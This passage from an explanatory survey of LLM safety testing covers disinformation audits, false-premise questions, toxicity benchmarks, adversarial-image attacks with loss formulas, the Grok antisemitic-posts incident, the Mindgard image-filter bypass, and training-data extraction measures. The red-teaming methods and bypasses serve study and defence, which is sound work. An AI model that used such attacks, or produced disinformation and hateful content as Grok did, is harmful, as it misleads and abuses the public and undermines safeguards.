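The group had tested direct requests on earlier versions of most of these platforms in 2023. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, then called Bard, produced disinformation in 2023 but not in 2025. Copilot went from no disinformation in 2023 to 14 of 30 in 2025. Claude produced none in either year.

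A chatbot that fails on none of 90 prompts may still fail on others. Even if the prompts were a random sample of possible requests, a chatbot that fails on 3.3% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of resisting all 90, because $0.967^{90}\approx 0.05$. The prompts came from the 2023 study, so the result shows resistance only to familiar methods. An attacker can also switch platforms after a refusal. Gemini produced disinformation for every character prompt that ChatGPT and Claude resisted.

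#### Why the two results are not a before and after

The two studies tested different things, so the fall from 88% in the first to zero for two chatbots in the second does not necessarily show rapid progress, though newer models may well be safer.

| | System-prompt study | Consumer study |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attack | The chatbot's operator | The user |
| What the user asks for | Health information | Disinformation |
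| Access | Programming interface | Consumer website |
| Who is misled | The user | Later readers |
| Test | 10 questions asked twice, 5 models | 90 prompts sent once, 6 platforms |

On a consumer website, the company controls the system prompt and can add its own filters. A customer using the programming interface writes the system prompt and may get fewer of these protections. ChatGPT's zero therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would refuse a malicious system prompt, which the second study didn't test, and the 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't show how the Claude website would have treated a user who asked for a hoax. Measuring progress would require running the same attack on old and new models through the same kind of access.

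### Questions that contain a falsehood

A question that asks why something happened assumes that it did. Developers train models to be helpful, and the most obviously helpful reply is to give a reason. To correct a false premise, the model has to tell the user they are wrong instead of answering the question.

Reasoning before answering helps models only a little with questions that contain false premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested widely used models on questions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than other models, but they still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false premises. Their answers also still depended on how strongly the user expressed the premise.

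A small false detail in a question can mislead a chatbot. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC News stories in February 2026. Some of the American and Canadian questions also had a version with one detail made false, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots answered 88–96% of the original questions correctly but only 19–70% of the altered ones. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

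A model can notice a false premise and still answer incorrectly. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the correct final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged 59% but was correct 70% of the time, because its searches often found the right facts. GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy, at 19%. A user who reads only the final answer would do better with Grok than with Gemini, but would less often learn that the question contained a mistake.

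#### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has audited chatbots regularly since 2024. A typical audit uses ten false claims from the news. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question, then a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and finally a "malign" prompt, which requests something like a news story or social media post that spreads it. The overall rate combines the results from all three types of prompt.

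NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of replies that debunked the claim must have risen from 51% to 65%. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gave a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots.

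These rates vary so much from month to month that two audits cannot establish a trend. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims only 20% of the time that month. If NewsGuard had used July for its annual comparison, it would have found almost no increase.

The main problem is that there are only ten claims. Eleven chatbots and three prompts per claim give 330 replies, but replies about the same claim tend to succeed or fail together, because the chatbots search the same web. If *m* is the number of replies per claim and ρ the correlation between them, then 330 replies are worth only

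$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{330}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *m* = 33 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, that is about 45. The 95% margin of error around a rate of 28% would then be about 13 percentage points, compared with 5 if all the replies were independent.

Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists rates of false replies for August 2025, from 10% (3 of 30) for Claude to 57% (17 of 30) for Inflection's chatbot. That gap is large enough to be meaningful, but a difference of two or three replies would not be.

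NewsGuard also published results by prompt type for two chatbots it tested in April 2026. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) used false claims about the war in Iran. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) used false claims from Russian and pro-Iranian sources. The table shows how many replies repeated the false claim.

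| Chatbot and claims | Neutral and leading questions | Malign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, Iran war, English | 7 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Le Chat, Iran war, French | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude, Russian claims | 3 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude, pro-Iranian claims | 4 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

In English, Le Chat repeated a false claim in reply to one of ten neutral questions and six of ten leading questions, which assumed the claim was true. Claude's results for the pro-Iranian claims show that a model can refuse to spread a falsehood on request and still repeat it to someone who asks about it. A request for propaganda is easy to recognise as something to refuse, but a question about an oil deal looks ordinary, so refusal training offers little protection if the model doesn't identify the claim as false.

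NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. NewsGuard (2025) says its data are used to fine-tune AI models and provide guardrails for them, so it may gain business when developers worry about false claims. It also chooses the claims, writes the prompts and judges the replies. Some critics object to the leading and malign prompts. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends them as realistic and offers researchers fresh prompts so they can test the chatbots themselves.

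NPR's test in July 2026 provides a partial check. NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, along with fact-checks. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question for each claim. NPR judged the replies and counted those that mixed correct and misleading statements as failures. Six popular chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

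NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a similarly narrow standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often.

### Languages and countries

The language of a question affects which sources a chatbot finds. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) describe how NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims. In response to neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, although the published subtotals suggest that the Mandarin figure is closer to 32%. When asked in English about a supposed petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Mistral's chatbot said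 there was no credible evidence for it, but in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Chinese state media. However, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did slightly better in Mandarin than in English.

Khan and colleagues studied whether models without web search would write false articles on request. Their dataset, GlobalLies, has 440 requests based on false claims that circulated in eight regions in 2025. Native speakers collected the claims from fact-checkers. The team translated every request into eight languages so they could compare a model's responses to the same request across languages.

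The first tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and native speakers labeled the replies. In English, Llama wrote 68% of the requested articles about the United States and 69% of those about Nigeria. In Nepali, it wrote all the articles about Nigeria. GPT-4o's rate for Cameroon rose from 77% in English to 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. Translating a request could therefore turn many refusals into articles, although both models already agreed to most requests in English.

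The researchers then replaced the names in the requests to cover countries around the world. They gave Llama 669,280 prompts across the eight languages and also used it to classify its own replies. Its classifications matched human labels about 90% of the time. With English prompts, Llama wrote false articles about the United States 65.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for Yemen and 83.3% for Eswatini.

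Rates tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries. Some of the difference may also come from how plausible a claim sounds. A model might refuse to write that a city has banned women from driving if its training data covers that city well, but write the same claim about a place the data covers less. Weaker protection for poorer countries could therefore result from gaps in training data as well as from uneven safety training.

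The team also ran the prompts through three versions of Llama Guard. The table shows the share of prompts each version flagged as unsafe, newest version first.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 46.7% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| English | 42.6% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Nepali | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| French | 37.8% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
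| Turkish | 33.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Farsi | 31.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Igbo | 9.1% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

Khan and colleagues attribute most of Llama Guard 3's improvement to its new defamation category. The category helps when a request accuses a named person of something, but the filter checks only the request and cannot determine whether the accusation is true, so a journalist writing about a real scandal could also trigger it. The researchers conclude that filters work less well in languages with little training data. The results for Igbo fit this conclusion, but Llama Guard 3 flagged more prompts in Urdu than in English.

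*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) also found the most refusals and disclaimers in English, closely followed by German. When the researchers asked for texts that argued against a disinformation narrative, about as many of the results agreed with the narrative as disagreed, so a user trying to rebut a hoax could get a text that supports it.

### From output to readers

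The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 active pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, many of them AI-generated, which spread 207 false claims. In 2025, according to Marchl and colleagues, it published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims. The network was therefore repeating fewer claims far more often, with an average of about 17,000 articles per claim in 2024 and 55,000 in 2025. These figures measure only output, and a campaign can publish a great deal without anybody reading it.

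NewsGuard believes the network is trying to fill search results and chatbot answers with its claims. If so, it can reach people who never visit its websites, and citations in chatbot answers are a better sign of its influence than the number of articles it publishes. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated the network's fabricated story about a Moldovan politician. In April 2026, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media every time it repeated a Russian claim in reply to a neutral or leading question. NPR found that chatbots cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

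These audits show that propaganda can get into chatbots' answers, but they don't show how many users see it, because the auditors chose questions about claims they knew to be false. The number of people who receive a false answer is roughly

$$\text{users}\times\text{share who ask about the claim}\times\text{rate of false answers}$$

Suzgun and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If one in 10,000 asked about such a claim each week and a quarter of them got a false answer, 20,000 people would be misinformed weekly. If one in a million asked, it would be 200. The audits estimate only the share of answers that are false, not how many people ask. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare", but only the companies have the data to determine how rare.

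Disinformation that people request from models is just as difficult to trace. A developer can see which accounts asked for false articles, and can describe them in a threat report, but it can't see who read the articles on other websites. A social media company can count a post's readers but often can't tell whether a model wrote it. Measuring a campaign's reach would require combining both sets of records. Suzgun and colleagues mention experiments in which conversations with AI shifted people's political attitudes, but the researchers provided the audience, so such experiments don't show how many people a campaign would reach.

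Refusals by the chatbots that refuse most often probably do little to limit a well-funded campaign, because its operators can use a more compliant chatbot or run an open-weight model with no filters. A chatbot that detects false claims can still protect its own users, including those who ask a misleading question in good faith.

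## Getting models to produce toxic content

A toxicity score depends only on the text, so researchers could measure toxic output early and in bulk. They began with models that had not been trained to refuse.

### Models that only continue text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) asked how often a pretrained model produces toxic text when it continues a sentence someone else wrote. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. Perspective's developers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They calibrated the scores, which run from 0 to 1, so that 0.7 means a 70% probability of toxicity.

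Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the team drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. When they scored the prompts alone, about 22,000 were toxic (0.5 or higher) and 77,000 were not. But half of the original 100,000 sentences had scored at least 0.5, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the beginnings of toxic sentences. These prompts are probably more likely to lead to toxic text than the beginning of an average sentence.

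The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, with up to 20 tokens in each. If $s_{it}$ is the toxicity score of continuation *t* of prompt *i*, the two measures for *n* prompts are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le 25}s_{it}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{t\le 25}s_{it}\ge 0.5\Big]$$

The first measures how toxic the worst continuation tends to be. The second is an attack success rate with 25 attempts and Perspective as the judge. The invented example below has three prompts and only four continuations of each.

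| Prompt | Scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| "Stir the custard until" | 0.02, 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.04 |
| "The waiter brought custard and" | 0.20, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "My neighbour says my custard" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the last column, 0.32. The toxicity probability is 33%, because one of the three prompts led to a toxic continuation (one scoring at least 0.5), although only one of the twelve continuations was toxic.

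Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and measured the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. It was 82% to 90% for toxic prompts and 44% to 60% for non-toxic ones. Even CTRL, when set to write like Wikipedia, reached 44% on non-toxic prompts. GPT-2 reached 48% on them. If all of those prompts were equally risky, only about 2.6% of GPT-2's individual continuations would have been toxic, since $1-0.974^{25}\approx 0.48$.

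The team also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the 48% only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. A method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations as it generates text, appeared to do best, at 17%. But PPLM was so slow that the team drew only ten continuations per prompt. With 25, the figure could have been as high as $1-0.83^{2.5}\approx 37\%$, so PPLM may not have been better than the extra training.

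### Questions written by another model

People can write only so many test questions for a chatbot by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write the questions and another answer them, while a classifier checked the answers for offensive content. The model being tested was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. It behaved as a chatbot only because of a written prompt, which, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), described a speaker who disliked offensive language.

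The question writer was also a copy of Gopher. When the team simply had it continue a list of questions to ask someone, it produced half a million different questions, and 3.7% of them led to offensive replies. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$-\log(1-r)$$

where *r* is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply with *r* = 0.5 earns 0.7 and one with *r* = 0.99 earns 4.6, so the writer learns to look for flagrant failures. A penalty for drifting from its earlier version kept the questions fluent and varied.

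With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions led to offensive replies. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the writer often reused a successful question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The 40% figure therefore mostly reflects one weakness, while the 3.7% figure covers a much wider range of questions. As with TAP, the judge also guided the search, so some of the successes may be replies it wrongly judged offensive.

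Paid human testers had found somewhat different failures. Their questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the untrained question writer. Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely. They concluded that a chatbot should end such a conversation as early as possible.

### Characters and wording

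ChatGPT had safety training, but its tone still depended heavily on the persona it was given. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used the system prompt to assign it 90 personas, then collected its statements about 123 subjects, including genders and races. Personas made its output up to six times as toxic as the default, and it was more abusive about some groups than others. The sixfold increase is the most extreme result, and it is only a ratio, so a model that is almost never toxic could become six times as toxic and still rarely insult anyone.

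DecodingTrust, a benchmark from the same year, likewise compared harmless system prompts with adversarial ones. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave DecodingTrust's test prompts to seven open models released between 2022 and 2024. For two of these models, they compared the base model with a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the toxicity probability.

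| Model | Toxic prompts: base | Toxic prompts: instruction-trained | Non-toxic prompts: base | Non-toxic prompts: instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 62.8% | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 79.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% |

Instruction training removed most of the toxicity in responses to harmless prompts but much less of the toxicity in responses to toxic prompts, which remained an effective way to elicit toxic content.

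These figures need some caution because the paper's definitions of its two metrics can't be right. It describes "toxicity probability" as an average score and "expected maximum toxicity" as the highest score a model could reach. But the base version of Llama has a toxicity probability of 98.8% on toxic prompts and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The numbers make more sense under the 2020 definitions, although the number of continuations may differ.

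Zhang and colleagues also looked for features of prompts that preceded very toxic output. They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each word in a prompt influenced the output. Nouns made up 25% of the influential words, more than any other part of speech, and some named minority groups. Main verbs of short, direct clauses were also common. They suggest that filters look for such nouns and structures. But nouns and main verbs are common in all English text, and the counts cover only prompts that led to very toxic output. To show that these features matter, they would have to compare those prompts with ones that did not lead to toxic output, or change the wording and see whether the output changed.

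### What toxicity scores get wrong

All these rates depend on a classifier, and its errors can raise or lower them. False alarms add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 1% of its continuations. If those errors are independent, the model will still have a toxicity probability of

$$1-0.99^{25}\approx 22\%$$

Occasional misses matter less. If a prompt leads to five toxic continuations, the classifier only has to catch one of them.

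The errors are systematic, however. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention a minority, such as a man saying that he is gay. One reason is that the classifiers rely too much on particular words. A model that answers users in African American English can therefore appear more toxic without insulting anybody, and a developer could improve a model's score by training it never to mention gay people. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found Perspective scored German text as more toxic.

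Classifiers also confuse using abusive language with discussing it. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) used language models to classify posts from before and after the attack of 7 October 2023. Previous studies had often misclassified neutral news reports and posts criticising antisemitism as antisemitic. Giving the models information about who had published each post reduced these errors.

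Classifiers can make the opposite error when hate is expressed politely. A calm paragraph arguing that some group is naturally inferior may contain no word that a classifier has learned to flag, and repeated attempts don't help if the classifier misses every such paragraph. Some replies are also toxic only in context. "Yes, all of them" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to a question about which immigrants are criminals. Perez and colleagues trained their own classifier partly because Perspective, which ignored the earlier conversation, had been inaccurate.

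These scores depend heavily on wording. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on the requests in four standard jailbreak test sets. It flagged 1.5% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, 3.5% in StrongREJECT and 4% in JailbreakBench. Nearly all of these requests are for something harmful, but most are politely worded.

The classifier behind a score can change as well. In 2020, Perspective was a convolutional neural network. By 2022, its developers had described a new generation based on transformers, the design that language models use. A text that scored 0.48 on the old version might score 0.52 on the new one, which would move it from non-toxic to toxic. A falling toxicity rate between 2020 and 2026 could reflect better models, a different classifier or both. Researchers can separate these effects by scoring the old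 and new output with the same version of the classifier.

### Toxic replies in public use

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, studied ordinary public use rather than laboratory tests, in which researchers choose prompts that might cause trouble. They collected 182,707 conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, from March to early October 2025. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%), most often for obscenity.

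Three people read all 366. The toxicity usually appeared after a user asked Grok to play a character or used slang and swearwords that Grok copied. One user, for instance, asked it to translate a message of sympathy about heavy rain in Nepal in the voice of a rapper, with swearwords added. The result was vulgar but attacked nobody, so even the 0.09% includes replies that many people would consider harmless.

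The rate could also be too low. Detoxify flagged no threats and no attacks on people's identity, although the period included 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic abuse. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected the data. Detoxify could also have missed some toxic replies.

#### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic stereotypes in its public replies. Its developer, xAI, stopped the replies that evening and apologised a few days later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed three lines that told Grok to speak frankly without fear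 of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. This resembles the copying of tone that Migliarini and colleagues found, except that here the system prompt encouraged it. It also resembles the way base models continue a toxic prompt.

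Elon Musk, who owns xAI, put more of the blame on users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users did provoke some of the posts, but Engadget notes that nobody had asked for others. The historian Angus Johnston, quoted in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. CBS News reported that Grok wrote that it had misidentified a person it had attacked, then made more antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

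The model itself may also have contributed. xAI said that the language model was not the cause, but on 12 July Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted by Maginative. He had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour with the system prompt. A change of instructions explains why the antisemitic posts started when they did, but an instruction to match the tone of a post contains no antisemitism, so the content had to come from users' posts or the model's training.

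Users therefore seem to have been responsible for some individual replies, but not for the episode as a whole. Hostile users were already on X before 7 July, whereas the system prompt changed that night. The evidence against the three particular lines comes only from xAI's own experiments. The episode was the second such incident in two months. According to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions in May, and xAI blamed an employee.

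### Images that elicit toxic text

Many models accept pictures as well as text, which gives an attacker another input to change. A picture is a grid of numbers, so a gradient search can adjust it in tiny steps instead of replacing whole tokens as GCG does. The attacker adds a pattern δ to an image *I* and limits the change in each pixel value to a small ε, so the picture can look almost the same to a person.

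Earlier attacks of this kind chose the pattern that would make the model continue a collection of toxic sentences. If $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the tokens of such a sentence, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}(\delta)=-\sum_{k}\log p\big(t_k\mid t_{<k},\,I+\delta\big)$$

Kim and colleagues suspected that the images earlier researchers had used to elicit toxic content mainly encouraged toxicity already in the text. To test this, they gave two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, unaltered pictures and started the models' replies with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Almost none of the continuations were harmful when the prompt's toxicity score was below 0.1, but about 20% were when it was above 0.9. Part of the success credited to the earlier images therefore came from the text.

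Their own method trains the image on mismatched pairs. The model reads the harmless beginning of a sentence, $b_{<k}$, and the image has to make a toxic word $t_k$ likely to come next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{B2T}}(\delta)=-\sum_{k}\log p\big(t_k\mid b_{<k},\,I+\delta\big)$$

At each step, the search picks one of the two objectives at random. The new one turns a harmless reply toxic, and the old one keeps the toxic text going in fairly natural sentences. A single image made this way worked with many different requests. Kim and colleagues report that it did better than the older kind of image across five test sets and four models, and that it also worked on models they had not used in the search. They judged the output with automated safety classifiers, and the models were small research systems, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial products.

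### Violent and sexualised pictures

In early work at Johns Hopkins University, researchers used adversarial prompts to get toxic images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, according to the OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023).

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British security company, had used a simple prompt to get gory and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4. Graphic Online carried the report as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard had told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but Mindgard said small changes to the wording still got past the safeguards.

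The prompt did not specify what the pictures should show, so a filter that checks only the prompt would have had little to flag. Catching the problem would have required checking the finished pictures.

Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and the report doesn't give the number of attempts, so the case shows that a failure was possible but not how common it was. The number of attempts matters. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the prompt also worked on Grok, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

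OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives rates for a newer system with several layers of protection. A language model checks the request before the image generator receives it. A second model, trained to reason about safety rules, checks the text and any uploaded pictures, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The table gives results for the larger of the two Images 2.5 models. The last column is the share of blocked and unsafe outcomes in which the user would have seen an unsafe picture.

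| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Users would have seen hateful pictures about as rarely as sexual ones. Most prompts in the hate category led to a safe picture, but prompts for sexual content seldom did, so the system relied almost entirely on blocking for that category. A weakness in the filters would therefore matter much more for sexual content.

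The previous version, Images 2.0, showed unsafe pictures for 1.64% of the prompts. The rate fell to 1.09% with the newer version, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in this measure for any category or overall. The underlying counts are small. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which would be consistent with a drop from four unsafe pictures to one out of 193 prompts.

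OpenAI ran the test itself, using automated labels that it says may contain errors. The test also used a fixed set of prompts and counted one outcome for each, whereas Mindgard changed its prompt after OpenAI blocked it.

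## How models memorise training data

In theory, a model would predict the next token best by memorising which token follows every sequence in its training data, as Savine (2024) points out in *AI Safety*, a study of memorisation in fine-tuned models. There is far too much data for that, so the model mostly learns patterns that help with many texts, such as grammar or the usual layout of a recipe. But if one custard recipe appears on several hundred websites, training pushes the weights towards its exact wording several hundred times.

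The weights make each word of the recipe very likely to follow the words before it, rather than storing the recipe as a file. Given the opening sentence, the model assigns a high probability to the recipe's next word. Once the program has added that word, the context matches the recipe even more closely, so the following word becomes likely too. The probability has to be high at nearly every step, because the probabilities multiply. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model will produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$). At 99% per token, it will produce the passage about 61% of the time.

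Memorisation concerns a particular sequence of words, so it differs from learning a fact. A model can learn from thousands of differently worded texts that custard contains eggs, and then express this in wording that none of them used. Memorisation also differs from guessing. Almost any model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly, whether or not its training data included a given page containing that sequence, so a match with the training data is evidence of memorisation only if the text would otherwise have been hard to predict.

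### Definitions and measures

The most common test is discoverable extraction. A researcher takes a passage *z* from known training data, gives the model its first *a* tokens and lets it write *k* more. If $f(z_{1:a})$ stands for what the model writes, the passage is discoverably extractable when

$$f(z_{1:a})=z_{a+1:a+k}$$

Usually *a* and *k* are both 50, and all 50 new tokens must match. The model normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token every time, so a single attempt decides the result.

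Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can miss memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding matched the training passage for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, so the output diverged there and never returned to the passage. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

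Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how many samples an attacker would need. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent samples have a probability of at least *p* of including the exact text at least once. If $p_z$ is the probability of success in one sample, rearranging the formula for repeated attempts gives

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For a passage that the model produces 1% of the time, a 90% chance of success requires

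$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.1}{\log 0.99}\approx 229.1$$

or 230 samples. A 50% chance takes 69 samples and a 99.9% chance takes 688. Nobody has to draw these samples to find $p_z$. The researcher runs the model once over the full passage, reads off the probability of each correct token and multiplies them.

With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection in its training data. Unlimited sampling would raise the rate to 9.04% but no higher, because the sampling method considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and could never produce a passage that required any other token. But greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. An attacker using sampling would need about 170 samples per passage to match the 1.3% rate with a 99.9% chance of obtaining each passage. How much repeated sampling matters depends on the text. Someone looking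 for a phone number may be able to check candidates elsewhere, so one correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones could be enough.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), allowing such changes raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for one open model.

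#### Counterfactual memorisation

Another approach asks what difference a training example made. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models that had the example *x* in their training data with models that did not. If *A*(*S*) is the model that results from training on a set *S*, and *M* measures its performance on *x*, then

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]$$

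Each term is an average over many random training sets. If models trained on an unusual custard recipe predict 80% of its tokens correctly and other models predict 30%, the recipe's counterfactual memorisation is 0.5. For a passage of ordinary cookery advice, the two figures might be 45% and 44%, a difference of 0.01.

Unlike discoverable extraction, counterfactual memorisation excludes general knowledge and predictable text. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the original experiments used 400 models and that high scores generally went to unconventional text, such as passages in capitals, tables, lists and multilingual text. The measure can give a low score to a famous passage that every model reproduces, because removing one of its many copies changes little. It is also impractical for large models, because training hundreds of them for the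 comparison is too expensive.

For privacy, the number of copies matters too. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, use an older definition that includes it. A string is *k*-eidetically memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training examples. A memorised phone number from a single web page (*k* = 1) is more worrying than a memorised software licence that appears in thousands of files.

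### What increases memorisation

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much text they could extract from GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They had access to the full training set, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Because most passages occur only a few times, the team sampled equal numbers of rare and frequent passages, with the most frequent appearing about 900 times. A passage counted as extracted only if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly, using greedy decoding.

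The share of passages extracted rose with model size, the number of copies and the length of the supplied context. Each relation was roughly log-linear:

$$\text{share extracted}\approx a+b\log_{10}x$$

where *x* is the factor in question and *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying *x* by ten therefore adds *b* to the share, whatever the starting point. For model size, *b* was 19 percentage points, so doubling the size added nearly six. The relation can hold only over a limited range, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

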